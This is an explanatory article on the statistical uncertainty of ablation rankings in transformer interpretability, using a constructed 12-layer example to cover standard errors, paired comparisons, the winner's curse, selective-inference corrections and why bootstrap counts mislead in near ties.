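# Is the Top-Ranked Layer Really the Most Important? Near Ties in Ablation Studies of Neural Networks

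## What an ablation ranking measures and why it is noisy

An ablation study of a neural network removes or replaces one part of the network at a time, measures how much the network's behaviour changes, and ranks the parts by the size of that change. The method is common in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, and the top-ranked part is the natural candidate for closer study. Sometimes the largest effects are nearly equal. Which part ranks first may then depend on the researchers' choice of prompts, how they removed parts, or the particular copy of the model they trained, and repeating the study could put the runner-up first.

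Most of these studies concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes each layer as an attention block followed by an MLP block, which is a small feed-forward network. An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between token positions. Each head and each MLP block takes its input from a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that sum. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

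This additive design makes ablation easy, because a researcher can replace the output of one head or layer and let the rest of the network run as usual. "Component" here means anything that can be ablated this way: a layer, an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, or an edge between two of them.

### From one prompt to a ranking

An ablation replaces a component's output, usually with zero, the component's mean output over a dataset, its output on some other input, or noise. These choices can give different rankings of the same model's components. Activation patching is more targeted. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from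 "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Zeroing the same component would also remove any information it carries about the language of the sentence or the kind of answer expected, so the measured effect would combine all of these.

The direction of the patch also matters. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run shows what breaks the behaviour, and putting a clean activation into a corrupted run shows what restores it. If a behaviour needs both of two components, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't restore it.

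The researcher then measures how much the ablation changed the model's behaviour. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses a common test sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes it with "John". The logit difference is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". A researcher could instead record the probability of "John", or accuracy, which records only whether "John" scores higher than "Mary".

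These metrics weigh the same change very differently. The logit difference is the log-odds between the two answers when all other tokens are excluded (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*). An ablation that lowers it from 5 to 4 reduces the probability of the right name, out of the two, from 0.993 to 0.982, or about one percentage point. An ablation that lowers it from 0.5 to −0.5, also a drop of 1, reduces that probability by 24 points and turns a right answer into a wrong one. A component that acts mainly on prompts where the model is already confident can therefore rank first by logit difference but lower by accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree. They warn that it can mislead too, because general damage to the model also raises the difference in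 a patched run that starts from the wrong answer.

With a metric in hand, the per-prompt effect of component *j* on prompt *x* is

$$d_j(x) = m(x) - m_{\setminus j}(x),$$

where *m*(*x*) is the metric for the intact model and the second term is the metric with *j* ablated. A positive value means that the model did better with the component than without it. The study averages the per-prompt effects over its *n* prompts,

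$$\bar d_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_j(x_i),$$

and sorts the components by this average. Averaging hides a good deal. A component with an effect of 0.5 on every prompt and one with an effect of 5 on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest have the same average, but the average of the latter swings with the number of sensitive prompts that happen to be in the sample.

Nobody runs an ablation study to learn about 200 particular sentences. The sentences stand in for a population: all sentences of this form, say, or all questions about capital cities. The true effect of a component is its average per-prompt effect over that whole population *D*:

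$$\mu_j = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,d_j(x)\,].$$

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the same target for edges. They note that methods for finding circuits (the subnetworks behind a behaviour) implicitly assume that such a population value exists, but that the results of these methods seldom come with a statement of uncertainty. If the ablation is random, the expectation is also taken over that randomness, as in Li and Janson's definition of importance.

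"Layer 7 has the largest effect" can mean that layer 7 has the largest average effect in this sample, which readers can check in the table, or that it has the largest true effect, which is an inference. Every sample has a top-ranked component, even if all the true effects are equal. Because the study picks that component for its large measured effect, the measurement tends to overstate the true effect.

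### A constructed example: 12 layers and 200 prompts

The numbers in this example come from no study. The later sections return to it.

A researcher ablates each layer of a 12-layer model in turn, on the same 200 prompts, and records the drop in logit difference. For every layer, the drop has a standard deviation of 0.40 across prompts.

| Layer | Mean drop in logit difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
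|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.028 | 0.465 to 0.575 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.445 to 0.555 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.028 | 0.355 to 0.465 |
| the other nine | below 0.30 | 0.028 | |

The standard error estimates how far a sample average typically falls from the population average. It is the standard deviation of the per-prompt values divided by the square root of the number of prompts, here 0.40/√200 = 0.028. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.055, to either side of the average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives these formulas for tests of language models, treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. The same formulas apply unchanged to ablation.

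The intervals for layers 7 and 8 overlap from 0.465 to 0.555, which is most of their length. The gap between the two layers, 0.02, is smaller than the standard error of either one. The data are consistent with true effects of 0.54 for layer 7 and 0.48 for layer 8, but also with 0.50 for layer 7 and 0.51 for layer 8. Adding prompts reduces this noise slowly, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of prompts. Halving it takes 800 prompts, and bringing it down to 0.005, a quarter of the gap, takes 6,400.

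Li and colleagues prove that a sample is very likely to rank the right component first if its lead is large enough. Their result is for attribution scores, which estimate each head's direct contribution to the logit difference, but the proof needs only averages of independent draws, so it also applies to ablation effects. Suppose the per-prompt effects have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.40. With 12 components and 200 prompts, the sample then ranks the right component first with at least 95% probability if its true effect exceeds the next one by more than about 0.20. The measured gap in the example is a tenth of that, but the bound is conservative, and a sample may still rank the right component first when the gap is smaller.

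Overlapping intervals do not prove a tie either, because both layers were tested on the same 200 prompts. If the prompts on which layer 7 matters most are also the ones on which layer 8 matters most, the difference between the two effects varies much less from prompt to prompt than either effect does, and even a lead of 0.02 might be reliable. The table does not show whether the two effects are correlated across prompts, so we cannot tell from these figures whether layer 7 is really first.

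### Four sources of variation

The 0.055 on either side of each average reflects only the variation from sampling prompts. The training run, the analyst's choices and random draws inside the ablation can also change the ranking.

Zero ablation involves no randomness, so two runs on the same 200 prompts give the same averages and the same ranking. This agreement does not make the ranking certain, because another 200 prompts from the same population would give different averages.

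Li and colleagues give no interval for prompt sampling in three of their four ordering schemes, on the ground that repeated runs of one input provide no evidence about other inputs. Their prompts are long strings of symbols, and in these three schemes the symbol counts determine the whole string, so each condition has only one prompt per count. Five runs selected the same heads every time. In the fourth scheme the order of the symbols is random, so the prompts differ, and the runs no longer all selected the same heads. The two least similar of three documented sets shared five of the nine heads that appeared in either.

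The variation between prompts is not small in real models. Méloux and colleagues computed edge effects in GPT-2 small exactly, one intervention at a time, with none of the usual gradient shortcuts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often close to half its mean. An average over 100 such inputs has a standard error of about 5% of the effect, which is ample for telling a strong edge from a weak one and poor for ordering two edges that differ by 3%. (The constructed example is somewhat noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.40 against a mean of 0.52 for the leader.)

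All of this assumes independent prompts. Researchers often write a handful of templates and fill in different names, and 200 prompts from ten templates contain less information than 200 unrelated ones. Miller shows how to correct the standard error for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 1.34 points, while the simple formula gave 0.44. The simple formula could understate the standard error by a similar factor in an ablation study built on templates.

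**Random draws inside the ablation.** Replacing a component's output with zero or with a fixed mean is deterministic. Replacing it with its output on a randomly chosen input, or with noise, is not, and then the per-prompt effect itself changes from run to run. If the researcher makes *K* fresh draws for each prompt and averages them, the variance of the final average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d_j) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{V_{\text{draws}}}{K}\right),$$

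where the *V* terms are the variance between prompts and the average variance between draws on one prompt. Miller derives this for the case where the chance lies in the answers that a model samples. Both terms shrink as *n* grows, so the common statement that more prompts help only with the draw of prompts needs a qualification: they also help with random draws, provided each prompt gets its own. More draws per prompt, on the other hand, leave the variance between prompts where it was. In Miller's worked case, right-or-wrong questions of evenly spread difficulty, a second answer to each question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of further answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

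If a run uses one random replacement vector for all prompts, that draw adds a shared error to every per-prompt effect, and averaging over prompts does not reduce it. Suppose that in the 12-layer example this error typically moved each layer's average by 0.03. The total standard error would be 0.041 with 200 prompts and still 0.030 with 20,000.

Mean ablation has a mild form of this problem, because the mean comes from a finite reference set. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of heads that take over when another head fails, estimates its means from 96 calibration prompts; a different 96 would give slightly different replacements for every test prompt. The study also scores how well single ablations find these backup heads, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The spread of this score over four prompt seeds was 0.007 for zero ablation, 0.008 for mean ablation, 0.011 for resampled activations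 and 0.018 for Gaussian noise. We would expect this pattern if the random methods add noise of their own, though four seeds is a small sample. Li and colleagues use 12 draws for each random method and one evaluation for each deterministic one, and report the spread over draws separately from the uncertainty about prompts.

Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data produces a different network. A study of one model includes only one training run, whether it uses 200 prompts or 200,000.

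*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how much ablation effects can vary between training runs. It zeroed each of the 16 attention heads in five separately trained copies of a model that sorts jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collision. The copies performed equally well, but the drop in mean logit difference from ablating a head had a standard deviation of 0.050 to 0.056 across them. The same six heads had the largest effects in every copy, but their order varied, so the top group is more reliable than the top rank. A lead of 0.02 between two heads would easily disappear with that much variation, unless their effects rose and fell together from copy to copy.

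Heads pose a further difficulty, because it may be unclear which head in one run corresponds to a given head in another. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of each of their small language models and matched each head with the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the similarity of the best match averaged about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) similarly reports that heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same point in training in every run, but their position in the network varied considerably. If head 3 of layer 5 ranks first in one copy, it may therefore have no counterpart in another, whereas layers can still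 be matched by number.

Differences between training runs add uncertainty to a general claim such as "layer 7 does this in 12-layer models", because the claim covers models from other runs. They add none to a claim about which layer of one released model matters most, since that model's weights are fixed.

An ablation ranking depends on the analyst's choice of prompt population, metric, ablation method, component size and averaging method. Unlike the prompts, these choices are not randomly sampled, so no standard error describes their effect. Méloux and colleagues therefore distinguish variance, a result's sensitivity to resampling the data, from robustness, its sensitivity to the method.

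More prompts do not help, because each choice defines a different true effect. Zero ablation and mean ablation each have their own μ for every layer. Even if a researcher had unlimited prompts and knew both sets of values exactly, layer 7 could lead in one and layer 8 in the other, with no error in either ranking. The choice of average matters in the same way. Of the two components with equal means described earlier, the steady one has a median effect of 0.5 and the one that acts on a tenth of the prompts has a median effect of zero, so switching from mean to median turns an exact tie into a clear lead. To find out how much a first place depends on such a choice, a researcher has to rank the components again using the alternative.

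## How often the top-ranked component is the right one

Once a study has fixed its prompt population, metric and ablation method, each component has a single true effect, and one component has the largest unless there is an exact tie. How often that component ranks first in a sample of prompts depends on the gap between its true effect and those of the other components, the number of prompts, and how much the difference in effect between components varies from prompt to prompt.

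### Two components

Suppose component A has a larger true effect than component B, and write δ for the gap. The study measures both on the same prompts, so it also has their paired difference on each prompt:

$$D(x) = d_A(x) - d_B(x) = m_{\setminus B}(x) - m_{\setminus A}(x).$$

Both effects include the intact model's score *m*(*x*), so it cancels when we subtract one from the other, and its variation across prompts does not add to the spread of the differences.

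A ranks first when the average of *D* over the sample is positive. From sample to sample this average varies around δ with a standard error of σ_D/√*n*, where σ_D is the standard deviation of the paired differences. With a few hundred prompts its distribution is usually close to normal, and then

$$P(\text{A ranks first}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma_D}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. A gap of zero gives one half, as it should. A gap of one standard error gives 84%, and a gap of two gives 98%.

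If both effects have standard deviation σ across prompts and their correlation is ρ, then

$$\sigma_D = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

The 12-layer example did not specify this correlation. Layer 7 led layer 8 by 0.02 on 200 prompts, and each layer's effect had a standard deviation of 0.40. The table shows the results for three possible correlations, where *z* is the measured gap divided by its standard error. The last two columns are calculated assuming that the true gap is also 0.02.

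| Correlation | σ_D | Standard error of the gap | *z* | Chance that the right layer ranks first | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.566 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 69% | 6,280 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.028 | 0.71 | 76% | 3,140 |
| 0.95 | 0.126 | 0.009 | 2.24 | 99% | 314 |

The correlation can also be negative, for instance if layer 7 matters on one template and layer 8 on another. At −0.5, the chance of ranking the two layers correctly falls to 66%. A researcher who has kept the per-prompt effects can compute σ_D directly as the standard deviation of the 200 paired differences, without estimating ρ.

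The assumption behind the last two columns is generous, because the true gap is unknown and the measured gap tends to be too large when the true gap is small. With a correlation of 0.5, the measured gap between two exactly tied layers would average 0.023, so a measured lead of 0.02 is about what a tie would produce.

The normal approximation can fail when a few prompts account for most of an effect. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that does not require normality. One importance score outranks another with probability at least 1 − ε if the sum of their variances is at most ε times the square of the true gap between them. The paper assumes independent scores, but the proof uses only the variance of their difference, so it also works for paired data. To guarantee at least a 95% chance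 of the right order, the bound requires a gap of 4.5 standard errors, compared with 1.64 under the normal approximation. With a correlation of 0.5 and a true gap of 0.02, that means 8,000 prompts instead of about 1,080.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the matter

Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the averages are 3.92 standard errors apart (1.96 for each), which is 0.111 in the example. A direct test of the gap has a lower threshold. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of either average, so the gap is significant at the 5% level once the averages are 2.77 standard errors apart, or 0.078. A positive correlation between the estimates lowers the threshold further but does not change the separate intervals of layers 7 and 8. The threshold is 0.055 with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.018 with a correlation of 0.95,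 just under layer 7's lead.

If two layers' confidence intervals do not overlap, the gap between their scores is always significant, because the standard error of the gap can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors, even at a correlation of −1. This assumes that the researcher picked the pair beforehand. Layers 7 and 8 were singled out because they scored highest out of twelve, and a formal test of which layer ranks first has to allow for that.

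### How many prompts it takes

Ranking the right component first is easier than showing that it belongs there. Suppose the researcher will claim a lead only if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 of its standard errors, the usual 5% level, and wants an 80% chance of reaching that threshold (this chance is the study's power). The measured gap varies around δ, and a normal variable exceeds a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre 80% of the time. So δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives

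$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With 200 prompts and a true gap of 0.02, the study in the example has a power of about 11% if the correlation is 0.5, and 61% if it is 0.95.

Halving the gap quadruples the number of prompts needed, because that number is proportional to the inverse square of the gap. A gap of 0.01 would require about 12,560 prompts at a correlation of 0.5 and 1,256 at 0.95, and no finite number would be enough for an exact tie.

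A study can save runs by giving more prompts to the leading layers. Methods for best-arm identification, the machine learning problem of finding the best of several options ("arms", after slot machines) with as few samples as possible, do this by giving extra samples to the leading candidates. In the example, layer 3 trails layer 7 by 0.11, nearly four standard errors at a correlation of 0.5, and the other nine layers trail by more than 0.22. Running all twelve layers on 3,140 prompts would take 37,680 ablated runs. If the researcher drops the ten trailing layers after the first 200 prompts and continues with only layers 7 and 8, the total falls to 8,280. Both layers should get the same new prompts to keep the benefit of pairing.

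Testing the results repeatedly as they come in raises the false-positive rate. A researcher who tests the gap at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly conclude that one of two tied layers matters more about 14% of the time. Sequential methods therefore use stricter thresholds, which keep the overall false-positive rate at the stated level however often the researcher tests.

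The number of prompts needed to separate two nearly equal leaders could still grow without limit. An indifference margin prevents this. The researcher chooses in advance the largest gap that would make no practical difference, and plans the study to find the right component only when the gap is at least that large. Bechhofer planned ranking experiments this way in 1954. With a margin of 0.05, a correlation of 0.5 and the example's 200 prompts, the better of two layers ranks first at least 96% of the time when the gap between them is 0.05 or more.

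The margin also helps the researcher interpret the result. At a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the gap between layers 7 and 8 runs from −0.035 to 0.075. It includes both zero and gaps larger than the margin, so the researcher can't tell which layer ranks higher or conclude that the two are equivalent. At a correlation of 0.95, the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.038, so layer 7 is ahead, but by an amount the researcher has already declared unimportant.

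How much a wrong choice matters depends on the purpose. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of randomized experiments such as online A/B tests, measures the loss as regret, the true effect of the best option minus that of the chosen one. For two independent groups, average regret is the gap times the probability of choosing the worse option. The same product applies to paired data, with the probability calculated from the standard error of the paired gap. In the example, with a true gap of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.5, average regret is 0.02 × 0.24, or about 0.005. This is close to the worst case, since average regret can never exceed 0.17 standard errors of the gap. As the gap grows, a wrong choice becomes less likely, and as it shrinks, less is lost by making one. A researcher who only wants a layer with a large effect, perhaps to edit it, loses little by taking the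 wrong one of two near-tied layers. If the aim is to explain the computation, the wrong choice can matter even in a near tie, because layers 7 and 8 may do different things.

### More than two components

If *k* components have exactly equal true effects, and their errors have the same spread and the same correlation for every pair, each component ranks first with probability 1/*k*. With twelve tied layers, for example, each layer has a one in twelve chance of ranking first.

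Tied layers are not equally likely to rank first if their standard errors differ. If one of the twelve tied layers has a standard error twice as large as the others', and the errors are independent, that layer ranks first about 22% of the time, because its estimates vary more and are therefore more often the highest. For the same reason, a component that acts strongly on a few prompts is more likely to rank first than one that acts steadily on all of them. It also ranks last unusually often, but studies seldom report which component ranked last.

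The best layer is less likely to rank first when it has several close rivals. With one rival 0.05 behind, it ranks first 96% of the time, as above. If all eleven other layers were exactly 0.05 behind, with the same correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it would rank first only 79% of the time. Components far behind add little to the risk that the wrong one ranks first, and in the example layer 8 accounts for practically all of that risk.

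### The winner's curse

Statisticians call the overstatement of a top-ranked effect the winner's curse. It arises even when each component's estimate is unbiased on its own. When twelve layers have the same true effect, each measured average is that effect plus an error, and the layer with the largest error ranks first. The largest of twelve independent standard normal draws averages 1.63, so the study overstates the top layer's effect by 1.63 standard errors on average, or 0.046 with the example's standard error of 0.028.

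Correlated errors reduce the overstatement. Error shared by all layers shifts every estimate equally, so it cannot affect which layer ranks first, though it still makes that layer's estimate uncertain. Only the remaining error causes the overstatement, which is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ), giving 0.033 at a correlation of ρ = 0.5 and 0.010 at 0.95. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. It would be about 2.6 standard errors for 144 tied components, the number of attention heads in GPT-2 small, if their errors were independent.

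The usual 95% interval around the top-ranked layer's estimated effect can also be unreliable. With twelve tied layers and independent errors, it contains the layer's true effect only 74% of the time. With two tied layers, coverage is still 95%, but the estimate is too high in three samples out of four.

When one component has a larger true effect than another, the overstatement depends on how often the weaker one could rank first. With a gap of 0.02 between two layers and a correlation of 0.5, the measured effect of the top-ranked layer exceeds that layer's true effect by 0.009 on average. At a correlation of 0.95, the excess is 0.0003, because the better layer nearly always ranks first. Berman and colleagues distinguish this error from the excess over the better layer's true effect, which is only 0.004 at a correlation of 0.5. The difference, 0.005, is the regret.

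Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, examine a trial of job training for American high-school dropouts that ran at 13 sites, about as many as the example has layers. In San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years, while the other 12 sites showed little effect. A later study tried to reproduce the San Jose programme at 12 new sites and found an effect of −$1,135, with a standard error of $1,315. In simulations based on the original trial, the ordinary estimate for the site with the highest estimate was too high about 85% of the time, and the ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true effect about 80% of the time.

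But when they corrected the San Jose estimate, it hardly changed, and they concluded that the winner's curse alone could not explain the failure. Similarly, in an ablation study, layer 7 may do worse on new prompts because it ranked first by chance or because the new prompts come from a different population.

### Correcting the winner's effect

The corrections below concern the size of the top-ranked layer's effect. In the calculations, we assume that the errors of the twelve layers are independent and that the nine weaker layers each have a measured effect of 0.10.

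The simplest correction is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure it on another. The new prompts had no part in the choice, so the ordinary average is unbiased and the ordinary interval is valid. With 200 new prompts, the interval is as narrow as the original one. To learn whether layer 7 is really ahead of layer 8, the researcher has to measure both layers on the new prompts.

A researcher without new prompts can split the old ones, using one half to choose the layer and the other to estimate its effect, but both steps become less precise. Choosing on 100 prompts instead of 200 multiplies the standard error of the gap by √2. In the example, with a correlation of 0.5 and a true gap of 0.02, this lowers the chance of the right order from 76% to 69%. The interval for the effect also becomes √2 times as wide. In Andrews and colleagues' simulations of the job-training trial, splitting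 the sample reduced the average true effect of the chosen site by over 25%. Cross-fitting repeats the procedure with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates. This recovers some precision, but in a near tie different layers may come out on top in the two halves, and the average is then not an estimate of either layer's effect.

With simultaneous intervals, the researcher can use all the prompts both to rank the layers and to estimate their effects. The researcher widens the intervals of all twelve layers until, 95% of the time, every one of them contains its true effect. The interval for the top-ranked layer is then valid, whichever layer that is. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted 5% error by twelve, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.87 and makes each interval 46% wider. It works under any dependence between the layers, but it widens the intervals by the same amount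 even when one layer is so far ahead that its ordinary interval would have been valid.

In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) criticise such intervals for being centred on an estimate that is probably too high. The intervals have to be widened downwards to cover the true value despite this bias, and the equal width added above the estimate is largely wasted.

Conditional inference uses the distribution of the winner's estimate given that it won. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) explain it with two options in the working-paper version of *Inference on Winners*. If layer 8 scored 0.50 and layer 7 won, layer 7 must have scored above 0.50, so its score follows a normal distribution with everything below 0.50 cut off. The method finds the true effects for which layer 7's score of 0.52 would not be unusual under this truncated distribution. The corrected estimate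 is 0.502, the true effect that makes 0.52 the median. The 95% interval runs from 0.368 to 0.573.

The interval's low end, 0.368, looks odd but follows from how the method rejects proposed true effects. For each proposed effect, take the probability that a layer with that effect would score at least 0.52, and divide it by the probability that it would score at least 0.50. The method rejects the effect as too low when this ratio is below 2.5%. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) expresses the same rule as a requirement that the winner's p-value be smaller than the error level times the next smallest p-value. At a true effect of 0.368, both probabilities are tiny, about 4 in 100 million and 1.4 in a million, but their ratio is 2.5%. The method therefore keeps this value even though it would require layer 7's estimate to be more than five standard errors too high. The interval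 extends further down when the runner-up's score is closer to the winner's.

Correlation between the layers also helps here. If every pair of layers has correlation ρ, the cut-off falls from 0.50 to 0.52 − 0.02/(1 − ρ). The interval runs from 0.436 to 0.575 at a correlation of 0.5, and is nearly the same as the ordinary interval at 0.95.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also propose a hybrid method to remove the absurdly low values that the conditional interval can include in near ties. It uses a small part of the permitted error, typically a tenth, to build a very wide simultaneous interval, then applies the conditional method only to values inside it. When Andrews and colleagues estimated the economic mobility of the top-ranked neighbourhoods in 50 American commuting zones, the average interval was 1.13 percentile points wide by the ordinary method, 3.58 by the hybrid and 21.46 by the conditional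 one.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes the zoom correction, which adjusts simultaneous intervals according to how many layers are close to the top. Its simple version starts from the Bonferroni interval for all twelve layers. If the weakest layer trails the top-ranked one by more than four times that interval's half-width, the method drops it, subtracts a small amount from the permitted error to cover the chance that it was a contender after all, and recomputes the half-width for the remaining eleven. It repeats this until the weakest remaining layer is too close to drop, and the final half-width sets the lower end of the interval. For the upper end, a lead of twice the half-width is enough to drop a layer, because the winner's curse makes an estimate too high more often than too low.

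In the example, the nine weak layers drop out, leaving three and a final multiplier of about 2.4. If the nine had effects just under 0.30, none would be far enough behind to drop when computing the lower end of the interval, so that end would stay at the Bonferroni value. When one layer is clearly first, the method approaches the ordinary interval. The method works under any dependence between layers, but only a second version can take advantage of high correlation, and it requires knowing the joint distribution of the errors. The same construction also gives a set of candidates for first place.

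| Method | 95% interval for layer 7 | Width |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.465 to 0.575 | 0.111 |
| 200 new prompts | new average ± 0.055 | 0.111 |
| Half the prompts to choose, half to measure | second-half average ± 0.078 | 0.157 |
| Simultaneous (Bonferroni) | 0.439 to 0.601 | 0.162 |
| Conditional | 0.368 to 0.573 | 0.206 |
| Hybrid | 0.422 to 0.575 | 0.153 |
| Zoom correction | 0.452 to 0.588 | 0.136 |

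Published comparisons disagree about which method is best. With 100 candidates and independent errors, Perry and colleagues found that the hybrid did extremely well, and that even the narrowest possible symmetric interval would improve on it only slightly. Zrnic and Fithian found it generally comparable to their own method, but more conservative with many candidates. Berman and colleagues, who mostly simulated two options, thought the hybrid's intervals were too wide. They also found that no correction was best for every purpose, and that the uncorrected estimate was hard to improve on for large gaps, because correcting a small bias adds noise.

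The methods also give different guarantees. Simultaneous, hybrid and zoom intervals contain the true effect in 95% of all studies, whichever component each study picks. Conditional intervals contain it in 95% of the studies that pick a particular component, such as layer 7. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, argue that a claim about one named winner needs the conditional guarantee, and in their simulation the zoom correction did not provide it. Their own method does, with much shorter intervals than the standard conditional ones. But it picks the winner partly at random, giving higher-scoring candidates better odds, so a study could name a component that did not have the largest measured effect. Measuring the winner again on a fresh sample gives the conditional guarantee without random selection, and running new prompts in an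 ablation study usually requires little beyond computing time.

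## Tests and confidence sets for the top rank

Even an exact figure for layer 7's effect would not show that it ranks first, because its rank also depends on layer 8's effect. Researchers often use the bootstrap to check a top ranking. In the 12-layer example, they would draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some prompts occur several times and others not at all. They would rank the layers on this sample, repeat the procedure perhaps a thousand times, and count how often each layer ranks first. This takes almost no computation, because it reuses the stored per-prompt effects instead of running the model again.

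Layer 7 would come first in about 76% of the redraws if the two layers' effects have a correlation of 0.5, and in 99% if the correlation is 0.95. In a near tie, this percentage can differ greatly from the chance that layer 7 would also come first on fresh prompts.

### Why bootstrap counts mislead in a near tie

On fresh prompts, component A ranks ahead of component B with probability Φ(δ√*n*/σ_D), where δ is the true gap and σ_D is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The redraws vary around the measured gap instead of the true one. If the measured gap is too large by *Z* standard errors, A comes first in a share of the redraws equal to about

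$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma_D} + Z\right).$$

All redraws come from the same 200 prompts and so share the same *Z*, which means that increasing the number of redraws from a thousand to a million does not reduce this error. If A and B are exactly tied, A has a 50% chance of ranking first on fresh prompts, but its bootstrap share of first places is Φ(*Z*), which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. One of the two components therefore ranks first in more than 90% of redraws in one study out of five, and in more than 95% in one study out of ten. Using more prompts does not help, because *n* drops out of the formula when δ is zero.

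Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking*, prove this for any fixed number of components. Their Theorem 3.1 expresses each gap as a multiple of 1/√*n*, the rate at which sampling error shrinks. The first part of the theorem states that, in large samples, the distribution of a component's rank over repeated studies depends only on these scaled gaps and on the standard deviations of the estimates.

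According to the second part, the standard bootstrap produces a distribution of the same form, but with every scaled gap shifted by the sampling errors of the original data. When a gap is fixed and *n* grows, the scaled gap grows without limit and the shift stops mattering, so the bootstrap recovers the right ranks. When two components are tied, or differ by about 1/√*n*, the shift does not become small relative to the scaled gap. The bootstrap is then inconsistent, meaning its answer does not converge to the right one as the sample grows.

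The shift makes the bootstrap understate the uncertainty in the ranks. Hall and Miller work through a case with five tied populations, in which one estimate is a standard error too high and the other four are exact. The bootstrap gives the overestimated population an average rank of 1.95 with a variance of 1.4, while the true average is 3 and the true variance is 2.

The third part of the theorem concerns a remedy, the *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap, which redraws only *m* of the *n* prompts each time. Smaller redraws are noisier, and if *m* is a small enough fraction of *n*, their noise swamps the error in the original sample. For two components, the share of first places becomes

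$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma_D} + Z\right)\right).$$

If each redraw samples 71 prompts from the 200, one of two exactly tied layers would rank first in more than 95% of redraws in only 0.6% of studies, compared with 10% of studies when each redraw samples 200 prompts.

Hall and Miller applied both versions of the bootstrap to 75 secondary schools in New South Wales, ranked by the share of final exams in which students earned a credit. The standard bootstrap's 95% intervals were more than 14 places wide on average. When they redrew only 35.5% of each school's exams, a fraction chosen by a tuning rule, the intervals grew by 58% on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks.

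The remedy works only if every gap is either much larger than 1/√*m* or much smaller than 1/√*n*. Small redraws make a gap of about 1/√*n* look like a tie. If layer 7's true lead is 0.02 and the correlation is 0.5, it would rank first on 76% of fresh samples, but it typically ranks first in 66% of redraws of 71 prompts. The choice of *m* is also partly arbitrary. In theory the best *m* grows with the square root of *n*, but the constant is hard to estimate. Hall and Miller's tuning rule includes a factor they could have set differently, though they report that the result is fairly robust to it.

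Their theorem also assumes that each population has its own independent data, whereas an ablation study measures all components on the same prompts. The two-component formulas above still hold, because they need only the average paired difference to be roughly normal. Hall and Miller suggest redrawing each variable's values separately for data with many weakly dependent variables, such as gene expression, but this would be a mistake in an ablation study with strongly correlated effects. At a correlation of 0.95, separate redraws would break the pairing and cut layer 7's share of first places from 99% to 69%. Redrawing whole prompts avoids this problem because it keeps all twelve effects of each prompt together.

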